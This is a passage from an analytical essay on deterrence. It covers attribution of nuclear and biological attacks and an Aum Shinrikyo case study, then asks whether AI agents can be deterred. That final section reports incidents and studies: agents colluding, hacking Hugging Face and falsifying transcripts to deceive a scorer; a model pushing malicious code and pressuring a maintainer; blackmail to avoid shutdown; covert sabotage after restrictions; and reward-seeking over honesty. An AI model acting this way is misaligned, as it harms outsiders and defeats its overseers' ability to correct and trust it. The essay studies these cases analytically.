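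Even so, a leader would have to be very confident to take this risk. When a reader suggested that a government might blame a rogue commander, Press imagined an Iranian official proposing this plan to the supreme leader, and predicted that the official would be hanged. A government that avoided a direct attack because it feared retaliation would be unlikely to rely on its enemies to show mercy.

The more serious objection is that terrorists might get the material without any government's approval. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2013), in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains*, considers theft much more likely than a deliberate transfer. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that the supplier could be an individual, like the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose network sold nuclear technology abroad.

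Since 2006 the United States has warned that it would hold a state "fully accountable" for helping terrorists get nuclear weapons. Litwak discusses whether this warning should extend to states that merely guard their material badly. The threat might make them improve their security, but he warns that it could also discourage them from working with the United States on those improvements. Fear of punishment could lead a government to hide a theft, just as it could lead one to hide a laboratory leak.

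### Does this carry over to pathogens?

Lieber and Press's argument depends partly on investigators trying harder when more people die. But the continuing dispute over COVID-19's origin shows that a huge death toll does not guarantee that investigators will find the source. An outbreak, unlike a bomb, may also look natural for weeks.

A pathogen also has many more possible suppliers than a nuclear weapon. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but a pathogen could come from a laboratory, a sick animal or a company that makes DNA to order. Kallenborn and Ackerman note in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that scientists had already built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Suppose a clue is 20 times as likely if one particular source was responsible as if any other was. With nine equally likely sources, the clue raises the probability that this source was responsible to 20/(20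 + 8), or 71%. With 500, the probability rises only to 20/(20 + 499), or about 4%.

A pathogen would be harder to trace than a warhead, because a laboratory can give away a vial and grow more, while a missing warhead leaves a gap in a small, closely guarded stock. A government would still need a group it trusted, and the group's members could reveal who supplied them. A contagious disease could also spread to the sponsor's own population. These are good reasons for a government not to give a pathogen to terrorists, but they do not support anything like a 97% chance of tracing it.

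### Different kinds of people who want mass death

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims that terrorists who want mass death might have. The examples below show that some of these terrorists still have something to lose.

| Aim | Example | What a threat might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that wanted a chosen few to repopulate the Earth | The members' own lives and freedom |
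| Destroy civilization | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to end industrial society | His freedom to continue his campaign |
| Start an apocalyptic war | Islamic State, which expected a final battle in northern Syria | Its territory and followers |
| Cause human extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity a "virus" | Perhaps only the fear of failure |

Anyone who deliberately causes human extinction has to accept their own death as well as everyone else's. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, found no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 did not try to kill the rest of humanity, while groups that hoped for an apocalypse generally expected some of their own people to survive it. A threat to kill those people could therefore matter to such a group, unless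 it believed that God would protect them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group needs a shared belief. They consider three kinds of belief most plausible: that destruction will bring a better world, that nature would be better off without people, and that ending all life is the only way to end suffering. They conclude that the risk of terrorists destroying humanity is extremely low for now, mainly because it would take great skill and resources, though new technology could change this.

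Terrorists without such skills might instead try to trick nuclear-armed states into fighting each other, for example with a false flag attack. Since the terrorists want retaliation against the wrong country, accurate attribution would do more to stop them than any threat.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. If a technology made such destruction easy, a few of them would be enough to cause it. Threats by definition have little effect on these people, so Bostrom considers much stronger preventive policing, among other measures. The size of this group depends on how much harm to themselves its members must be willing to accept, and some people who wanted to destroy civilization have tried hard to avoid such harm.

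### RISE, James Lee and the Palm Springs bomber

Two college students, Steven Pera and Allen Schwandner, founded RISE in Chicago in 1971. They planned to kill most of humanity with disease and to immunise their own members so they could start again. Some recruits went to the authorities, and police arrested the two founders in January 1972. According to the historian W. Seth Carus, they jumped bail and fled to Cuba.

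Pera and Schwandner wanted to survive and evidently feared prison, so threats might have deterred them. Their need for recruits also made them vulnerable to informers. If each of ten members has a 10% chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. Someone working alone avoids this danger but has to do everything themselves.

James Lee, who thought people should save the planet by not having children, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington in 2010. He wanted the channel to broadcast programmes promoting his ideas. Police negotiated with him for several hours and shot him dead when he aimed his gun at a hostage. Torres guesses that Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. But Lee's demands show that he wanted something from other people, which at least gave the police something to discuss with him.

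On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called the attack terrorism. Bartkus left writings and a recording in which he objected to people being born without their consent and argued for an end to life. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman had written that no violent group or individual had yet explicitly adopted the idea of ending all life to prevent suffering, but Bartkus came close to doing so.

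He seems to have expected to die, so prison was no threat to him. But prosecutors accused another man, Daniel Park, of supplying chemicals for the bomb. Park flew to Poland four days after the explosion, which suggests that he feared arrest. He died in custody in June 2025, before trial. If the accusation was right, the case fits the theory that suppliers have more to fear than attackers, but whatever fear Park felt beforehand did not stop him.

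People who do not fear prison may still fear failure. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that someone willing to die in a successful attack may be unwilling to start one that might achieve nothing. In the earlier inequality for attackers who fear failure, suppose B is 100 and the attacker counts dying for nothing as a loss, F, of 25. The attack is then worthwhile to the attacker only if its chance of success is above 20%. But if the attacker wants to die anyway, F may be close to zero, and even a tiny chance of success would make the attack worthwhile.

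Defences can still help by leaving such a person with only less harmful options. Bartkus wanted life on Earth to end, but he managed to attack only one building. Displacement is usually a drawback of strong defences, but forcing someone who wanted to start a pandemic to settle for a car bomb would be a great success.

Known cases are rare, but nobody knows how many people share these aims. Researchers mostly learn about those who publish their views, attack someone or get caught. They miss people who keep quiet and may count many who would never act. If one person in ten million seriously wanted to kill everyone, there would be about 800 such people in the world, and if it were one in a hundred million, there would be about 80.

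The number of people with the necessary skills is just as uncertain. If one in 10,000 people could make a suitable pathogen, and the skill were equally common among those who wanted to use it, the higher estimate would give an average of 0.08 capable attackers. If new tools raised the share to one in 100, the average would be eight, even if no more people wanted to attack.

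## Was Aum Shinrikyo beyond deterrence?

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death and had the money and the scientists to attempt it. Between 1990 and 1995 its members released bacteria and nerve agents in Japanese cities. Much of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study that the Washington think tank CNAS first published in 2011. The researchers interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row.

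### From yoga school to nerve gas

Shoko Asahara, a partly sighted acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He soon announced that an apocalypse was coming, and that he could prevent it if 30,000 people gave up ordinary life to follow him. By the end of 1989 only 390 had done so. By then he had begun to teach that only his followers would be saved, and that year he decided to hasten the apocalypse.

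The group's first crimes had more ordinary motives. When a follower drowned during a training exercise in 1988, the leaders secretly burned the body, because a scandal might have hurt their application for legal status as a religion. A few months later they strangled a witness who wanted to leave. Asahara then taught that an enlightened person may kill people to save them from accumulating bad karma. In November 1989 six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum recruits, together with his wife and one-year-old son.

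In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. He had reasoned that a defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction. He received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes.

Within weeks the group was producing what it hoped was botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by bacteria. Members sprayed it from trucks between 20 and 40 times that spring and summer. Their targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed the attacks. In 1993 they tried anthrax, but they released a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

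Asahara then came to favour chemical weapons, above all the nerve agent sarin. Two attempts to kill the leader of a rival religious movement failed in late 1993. The second poisoned one of the attackers so badly that he needed emergency treatment, which convinced many in the group that sarin worked. The group also built a factory intended to make 70 tonnes of sarin "to murder an unspecified number of people", according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. The factory never produced any, so all the sarin Aum used came from a laboratory.

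On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were due to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died. Trial records put the number of injured at 140, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, though other counts run to several hundred. The judges survived, but the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that all three fell ill and the court postponed its ruling, which was what Aum wanted.

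On the morning of 20 March 1995, five Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin on five Tokyo underground trains heading for the government district. *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks (March 20, 1995)*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injured. The injury figure counts everyone who received compensation. Danzig and colleagues think a few hundred people suffered severe physical harm.

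### Did Aum fear being caught?

Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the risk of punishment weakened the leaders' commitment to biological and chemical weapons. Accidents did not deter them either. After each failure, they changed the weapon or the method and tried again.

This persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aum lost little by failing except money, of which it had plenty. Nobody noticed the sprayings of 1990, so no arrests or public disgrace followed. F was close to zero in the formula for attackers who fear only failure, so even a small chance of success was enough to justify another attempt.

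The group also went to great lengths to avoid blame, which people who welcomed death or capture would have had no reason to do. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that it did not order bacteria from established collections, presumably because investigators might have traced the order. The Sakamotos' killers first planned to make the lawyer's death look natural, and later buried the three bodies in different prefectures. Shortly before the subway attack, members helped to firebomb Aum's own Tokyo headquarters as a false flag to win public sympathy, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The men who released the sarin took an antidote and burned their clothes afterwards. Four days later Asahara claimed that he and hundreds of his followers were themselves victims of poison gas.

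Many of the attacks also had aims that depended on secrecy. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, listed 12 chemical attacks for Danzig and colleagues. Ten targeted particular people, such as critics, a suspected informer, the rival leader and the Matsumoto judges. If Aum had been known to have gassed the judges, it could hardly have expected to benefit from the delay to its court case, so reliable attribution would have defeated the purpose of that attack.

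The biological attacks don't fit this account. In 1990 Aum tried to poison large numbers of strangers when no police raid was expected, and it planned a sarin factory far larger than it needed for assassinations. Asahara seems to have wanted both a catastrophe and an advantage over his enemies, and a threat could more easily have affected his pursuit of the advantage.

### Years of weak attribution

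The authorities came close to the group several times before March 1995.

| Date | What might have exposed Aum | What the authorities did | What Aum did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | An Aum badge left in the Sakamotos' home | Visited the group 16 days after the murders | Its leaders had already left for Germany |
| October 1990 | A fraudulent land purchase | Arrested three leaders | Dismantled weapons facilities that the police knew nothing about |
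| Summer 1993 | A stench from the anthrax work in Tokyo | Took samples but left them untested | Moved the work to the countryside |
| June 1994 | The Matsumoto attack | Suspected a local resident | Carried out six more chemical attacks by the end of January |
| July 1994 | A stench near its compound below Mount Fuji | Asked to enter, and gave up when Aum refused | Apparently destroyed the truck used in Matsumoto |
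| January 1995 | A newspaper report of sarin traces near the compound | Did not yet search it | Destroyed most of its chemical weapons |
| March 1995 | Fingerprints linking a member to a kidnapping | Planned a raid for 22 March | Attacked the subway |

By the end of 1994 Aum had carried out eight of the chemical attacks on Nakagawa's list, and police had charged nobody with any of them. A simple statistical rule estimates the chance of being caught next time as the number of times caught plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. For Aum, with no charges in eight attempts, this gives 1/10. If C is 400, as in the earlier examples, and punishment is certain once the police know the culprit, the expected loss is 0.1 × 400 = 40. That is less than the expected gain of 50, so even a calculating group would have attacked.

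Japanese experts told the Senate investigators that years of inaction had given the group a delusion of invincibility, and Bleek also thinks that the lack of consequences emboldened it. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who opposed Aum, writes that its crimes grew worse after Matsumoto. All of them were judging with hindsight, but if they are right, the group did respond to its chances of being punished. Danzig and colleagues leave open whether religious conviction, recklessness or weak policing explains why fear of punishment had so little effect. Aum faced hardly any threat of punishment, so its behaviour cannot show how it would have reacted to a serious one.

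Aum deterred its members more effectively than the state did. Followers knew that leaving could mean death. When Nakagawa became depressed after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month, with recorded sermons playing day and night. Asahara also used the state's penalties for his own purposes. A few days after the murders, he gathered the killers and, without mentioning the Sakamotos, had an aide read out the law under which they could be executed.

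Suppose a member thinks that going to the police carries a 30% chance of death, at the hands of either the group or the state, while staying silent carries a 5% chance of eventual execution. Silence is safer, even for someone who fears death and regrets the crime. A heavier penalty for murder would not change this. Offering protection and leniency might, by making it less dangerous to go to the police, and better detective work might, by making it more dangerous to stay silent. One of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, ran away in 1990 with about $1.5 million of the group's money. He used what he knew to bargain with Asahara for part of the money, and kept quiet.

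### The newspaper report and the raid

On 1 January 1995 the front page of the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that soil near Aum's compound contained traces of sarin. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that his superiors, fearing a raid, ordered him to get rid of all the illegal chemicals, including about 20 litres of sarin. Another leader disposed of the biological agents. They disguised the factory by hanging sheeting over the outside and putting a statue of the Buddha at the entrance. The work took until the end of February.

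The account that Aum destroyed its sarin because of a newspaper article therefore holds up, with two qualifications. Nakagawa kept one of the ingredients, to the surprise of the group's chemist, and Aum later used it to make the sarin for the subway attack. The group also kept trying to kill people, even though fear of a search had made its leaders give up weapons that could incriminate them. On 4 January, three days after the article, a member attacked the head of an association of Aum's victims with the nerve agent VX, and another VX attack followed later that month.

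In March Aum learned that the police were about to raid it. The sources agree that this prompted the subway attack, but differ on its purpose. Japan's Ministry of Justice says that Asahara wanted to prevent the raid. The Senate investigators report that the leaders hoped to delay it long enough to flee or destroy evidence. Danzig and colleagues add that the attack was timed for a shift change at the nearby police headquarters, and was probably also meant to fulfil Asahara's prophecies and help Aum seize power.

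The threat of arrest no longer restrained the group because its leaders already expected to be punished, the case covered by the earlier inequality. Suppose they put their chance of punishment at 90% if they did nothing and 95% if they attacked. Attacking would then add only 0.05 × 400 = 20 to their expected loss, less than the expected gain of 50. If they believed that chaos in Tokyo would cut the chance of punishment to 70%, attacking would reduce their expected loss by 0.2 × 400 = 80, so it would look worthwhile even if they cared nothing for the apocalypse.

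The raids went ahead within days anyway, and police arrested Asahara in May.

Police pressure probably also made the attack less deadly. Aum had to replace its destroyed stock in a hurry, and the new sarin was much less pure. The Senate report suggests that the group was also hampered by the loss of the truck it had used in Matsumoto, which it had apparently scrapped when police came to the compound in July 1994. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the subway attack could have killed many more people if Aum had kept its earlier stock. If pressure doubles the chance of an attack but cuts the expected deaths per attack to a tenth, total expected deaths fall by four-fifths. An unannounced raid in January would have been better still, because it would have caught the leaders with their weapons and given them no time to retaliate.

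### What better policing could have changed

The murder of the Sakamotos probably gave police their best opportunity to stop Aum. The six killers included Hideo Murai, who later oversaw the production of sarin, and Nakagawa, who helped to make it. Arresting them in 1989 would have removed much of the group that later ran the weapons programmes. In Schelling's terms, the arrests would have been force rather than deterrence, because they would have worked whether or not the killers feared prison.

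According to Bleek, nobody tested the samples from the summer of 1993 until after the subway attack. A test at the time would have revealed anthrax a year before the Matsumoto attack. The strain was harmless, but Aum would have struggled to explain why it was spraying anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood.

After Matsumoto, the police focused on a resident who had weedkiller and other chemicals at home. The Senate report describes him as a former chemical salesman and says that nothing in his house could have produced the gas. Three judges who were about to rule on a case involving Aum were sleeping near the release. Considering motive would have helped the police here, although in the Solar Sunrise hacking case an obvious motive led investigators to the wrong suspect. Suppose the police at first thought an accident by the resident was 95% likely and an attack on the judges 5% likely. Evidence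 100 times as likely after an attack as after an accident would have raised the probability of an attack to 5/(5 + 0.95), or about 84%.

Others were more suspicious. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ) reports that anonymous letters linking Aum to Matsumoto reached journalists from the autumn of 1994. In January 1995 the American analyst Kyle Olson argued that Matsumoto had been a terrorist trial run and that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway. In the nearly nine months between the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks, Aum also used VX to kill Tadahito Hamaguchi, an office worker it suspected of being a police informer.

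However, no Japanese law then prohibited making poison gas, so knowing that Aum had made sarin would not have been enough. The police needed to connect the group to a particular murder, attack or kidnapping. Even if the chance of identification, a, had been close to 1, the chance of punishment, r, could have stayed at zero until somebody was hurt.

Visible policing had some effect even when the police did not know what they were looking for. The arrests of October 1990 were for a land fraud, but Aum took them as a sign that a search was coming. It removed all trace of its weapons work and did not resume it until 1992. Disputes with neighbours and the courts also took up the time of the few leaders who ran the programmes. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can badly disrupt a programme like Aum's even if it does not deter the people behind it.

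Regular inspections might therefore have kept the laboratories closed for longer. But the group could also move, as it did when neighbours in Tokyo complained about the smell. The clashes of 1990 also strengthened its belief that the world was conspiring to destroy it, so pressure that interrupts a weapons programme can make its leader more determined to have one.

On this evidence, Aum's leaders could be frightened out of keeping weapons where the police might find them. Better detective work might also have deterred some of the attacks on individuals. Nothing in the interviews suggests that a threat would have changed Asahara's wish for a catastrophe. But he depended on about a dozen people to cause one, and several of them had doubts.

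### How far one group can be a guide

Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, called Aum the only organisation known to have tried to acquire and use military poisons on a large scale. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, writes that Aum is still the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policy makers, even after 11 September 2001.

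A single case like Aum can refute the claim that apocalyptic believers never fear the police, but it cannot establish how often they can be deterred. Aum also had unusual freedom, because Japanese police were reluctant to investigate religious groups and few people then worried about terrorism. A similar group today would probably attract attention sooner.

The evidence about Aum is incomplete too. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk to Danzig and colleagues. Those who did talk were recalling events from 15 or more years earlier, and the researchers had to correct part of their account of sarin production for the second edition. Japan hanged Asahara and six of his followers on 6 July 2018, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018), so some questions may never be answered.

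Aum may have been a poor example of what terrorists can do with biology. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that cults may be the least suited to such work, since a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. Asahara gave the job to Endo, who had trained with viruses, not bacteria, and he kept it despite repeated failures because he ranked high in the group. A more level-headed group might be better at making weapons. It might also be easier to deter, but we can't tell from Aum's case.

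Danzig and colleagues concluded that terrorists would find chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones. They argued that a trained chemist can learn much of the work from publications, whereas growing microbes takes practical experience that few people have. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the first edition appeared, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Bleek reports that Asahara, after his failures with biological weapons, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

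That conclusion is less reassuring in 2026. Danzig and colleagues already acknowledged in 2012 that synthetic biology was making it easier to create dangerous organisms. DiEuliis and Giordano think such tools are now bringing state-level abilities within reach of small groups. Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and AI models can probably correct bad judgement more easily than they can replace laboratory practice. Chemical weapons may still be easier than biological ones. But Tokyo escaped in 1990 because biological weapons were too hard for Aum, and a group with the same aims today might find them easier.

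## Can AI agents be deterred?

Aum's leaders destroyed their sarin because they feared a police search. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. It has no body to imprison and may run for only a few hours. In July 2026, such agents broke into a real company's computers without anyone telling them to.

### What would count as punishment?

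People can shut an agent down, retrain the model behind it, or take away its money, computing power or permissions. These measures may deter an agent even if they cause it no pain. For example, an agent trying to book a flight can't book it after someone switches it off, so the prospect of a shutdown may influence what it does.

| Penalty | What the agent would lose | When the loss would matter |
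|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The chance to finish its task | No other copy would finish the task |
| Retraining | Later versions with the same aims | Its goal depends on what later versions do |
| Loss of resources or permissions | The tools it works with | It still needs them |

Developers also use penalties in training, lowering a model's score when it does something they don't want, but training is not a threat. A threat changes what an agent expects to follow from an action without changing its aims, whereas training changes the model itself, so that it may choose differently even when it expects no penalty. Schelling's puppy, for example, can learn even though it cannot understand a threat. Removing the threat would distinguish the two, because an agent that was only deterred will then attack but a well-trained one still won't.

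### Copies, short lives and routine shutdowns

Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent that is sure to succeed if it keeps running. If it works alone, it loses 100 when it is shut down. If copies elsewhere have a 90% chance of finishing the task without it, its expected loss is only 10. Retraining the model would change every copy, but only if the developer controls them all.

An agent whose goal ends with its task loses nothing from a penalty imposed after the task is over. It is also unclear whom to punish, because thousands of agents with different instructions may run on one model before a successor replaces it. Punishing the successor deters today's agent only if that punishment would set back the agent's goal.

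Developers routinely shut agents down and retrain models, even when nothing has gone wrong. This makes q, the chance of the same punishment without an attack, very high in the earlier inequality. If an agent expects a 95% chance of shutdown after an attack and a 90% chance otherwise, and C is 400, the threat has a weight of only (0.95 − 0.90) × 400 = 20, so the agent would still carry out an attack with an expected gain of 50.

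If winning would put an agent beyond its overseers' reach, it faces punishment only when it fails, so an agent that expects to win has even less to fear. Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent (B), punishment would set it back 400 (C), and a failed attempt has a 50% chance of being punished. An agent with a 50% chance of success expects to gain 50 and lose 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100, so it holds back. With a 90% chance of success, it expects to gain 90 and lose 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 20, so it goes ahead. A threat that deters today's agents may therefore fail against more capable ones.

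### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret code called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

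The agents did respond to one penalty, although it didn't exist. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they worked out how to produce the right flag without using the intended flaw. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for this. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the imagined scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in it.

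This is another case of displacement. The risk of failing a check led the agents from simple cheating to breaking into another company, and it also made the evidence less reliable. The agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though Wijk and colleagues found only small-scale tests.

Some agents weighed the risks to their own tasks. One had prepared an experiment to learn about the scorer on behalf of the other agents. It cancelled the experiment because it estimated that running it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of spoiling its own result.

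Agents with less to lose took such risks more readily. Organisers among the agents recruited others that had nearly used up their computing budgets, or that expected to fail because they had already seen the flag. One agent still had a very large budget but gave up its run after concluding that its chance of success was probably close to zero. If passing is worth 100 points, a 20% risk of ruining the run lowers an agent's expected score by 16 points when its chance of passing is 80%, but by only 1 point when that chance is 5%. If an overseer lets an agent conclude that it has already failed and leaves it running, the agent has less reason to be cautious. Aum similarly had less to lose once it expected the police raid.

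Nobody had threatened these agents with a penalty for hacking, so we can't tell whether a threat would have worked. They seldom considered how people might react. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the peak joined the attack, and agents often noted that it was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. Three to six considered alerting a human, but none alerted one.

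Informers exposed the Chicago group RISE, and a human conspiracy of 700 people would be even more likely to leak. But about 95% of the agents ran on the same research model. Copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, so informers may pose little risk to a group of copies.

Force and denial seem to have ended the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some of them waited for their access to come back.

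Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and the agents made errors. The researchers' account of motives is therefore less certain than their account of who took part.

### Replaying an attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). During a hacking test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. No real-world harm followed,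 according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to see what would have stopped the model. They started the replays just before the attack and edited the summary that served as the model's memory of its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 attacked in every replay. When they also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

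A plain prohibition with no penalty attached cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, though with so few replays the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues varied what the model knew about its target but not the consequences it would face, so their results don't show how it would respond to a threat of shutdown.

A threat could fail if the agent doubts that the penalty is real. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in this comparison did the same. Mythos 5 also tended to conclude, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. If an agent reasons the same way about a threat and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the penalty is real, an expected loss of 80 shrinks to 8.

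In a larger experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined what led models to stop.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
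| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

When a model stops because of practical obstacles, that is an effect of denial, and the model may attack once the obstacles are gone. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5's 1%. When models stopped because the attack was harmful or outside their task, training and instructions are the more likely explanation, since nobody had threatened them.

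But the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that somebody was testing their behaviour. They may have held back only because of that suspicion, in which case they would not hold back when they didn't suspect an observer. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake.

### Models that follow their grader

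*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that expected consequences can change a model's behaviour. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. The versions came from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training reinforces whatever scores well.

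The researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Both then faced coding tasks in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
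|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When only the expected reward changed, the late version went from usually breaking its promise to usually keeping it. A threat might well work on such a model if it believed that a monitor would catch it and lower its score. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more strongly than earlier ones did when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with an invented European law.

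However, a model that behaves well to satisfy a grader loses that reason when there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues add that some models might satisfy graders only to protect another goal, and could stop once the graders had lost their power over them. A developer relying on this kind of obedience would have to keep a and r high wherever the model worked. The study also covers only coding tasks, and its evidence that this tendency grows as reinforcement learning continues comes from o3 alone. The result shows sensitivity to reward rather than fear of losing something later, since a low score is not a shutdown.

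### Threats that provoke

A threat can even give an agent a reason to attack. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The model in such a scenario was going to be replaced however well it behaved, so restraint could not protect it. Although the planned replacement was not a deterrent threat, the result shows what can happen when q is close to 1.

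Anthropic has since reduced this behaviour through training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. Harmful acts fell only from 22% to 15% of runs, averaged over three tests. When the examples also gave good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

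Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original test, according to The Next Web (2026). These scores may overstate the improvement in some of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those it had trained on.

Taking away permissions does not reliably restrain an agent either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company where an agent had objected to an experiment and the project leader had restricted its right to post messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would probably restart it. The other 11 models all interfered openly in some runs, but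 only one acted secretly, and only once.

The researchers were looking for scenarios that produce bad behaviour, and the figures don't isolate the effect of the lost permission. Still, the model hid its actions because it expected people to undo them, much as people hide a mistake when they expect blame.

Agents can also try to coerce people. In a real case that Lynch and colleagues describe, a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

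### Would rights give AI systems something to lose?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems a reason to remain at peace with people. They consider AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has little to lose by attacking, and people who know this have reason to attack first. Both sides would be better off if neither attacked, but neither can trust the other to hold back.

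Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Both sides could then gain from trade year after year, and an attack would put those gains at risk. In the inequality, this raises C, because the system now has something to lose, and lowers q, because good behaviour protects it.

Suppose an AI system gains 5 a year from trade. An attack would end the trade and has a 50% chance of bringing the system 150, so attacking is worth 75 on average. If the system expects the trade to last 20 years, trading is worth 100, and it keeps trading. If it expects people to withdraw its rights after ten years, trading is worth only 50, and it attacks.

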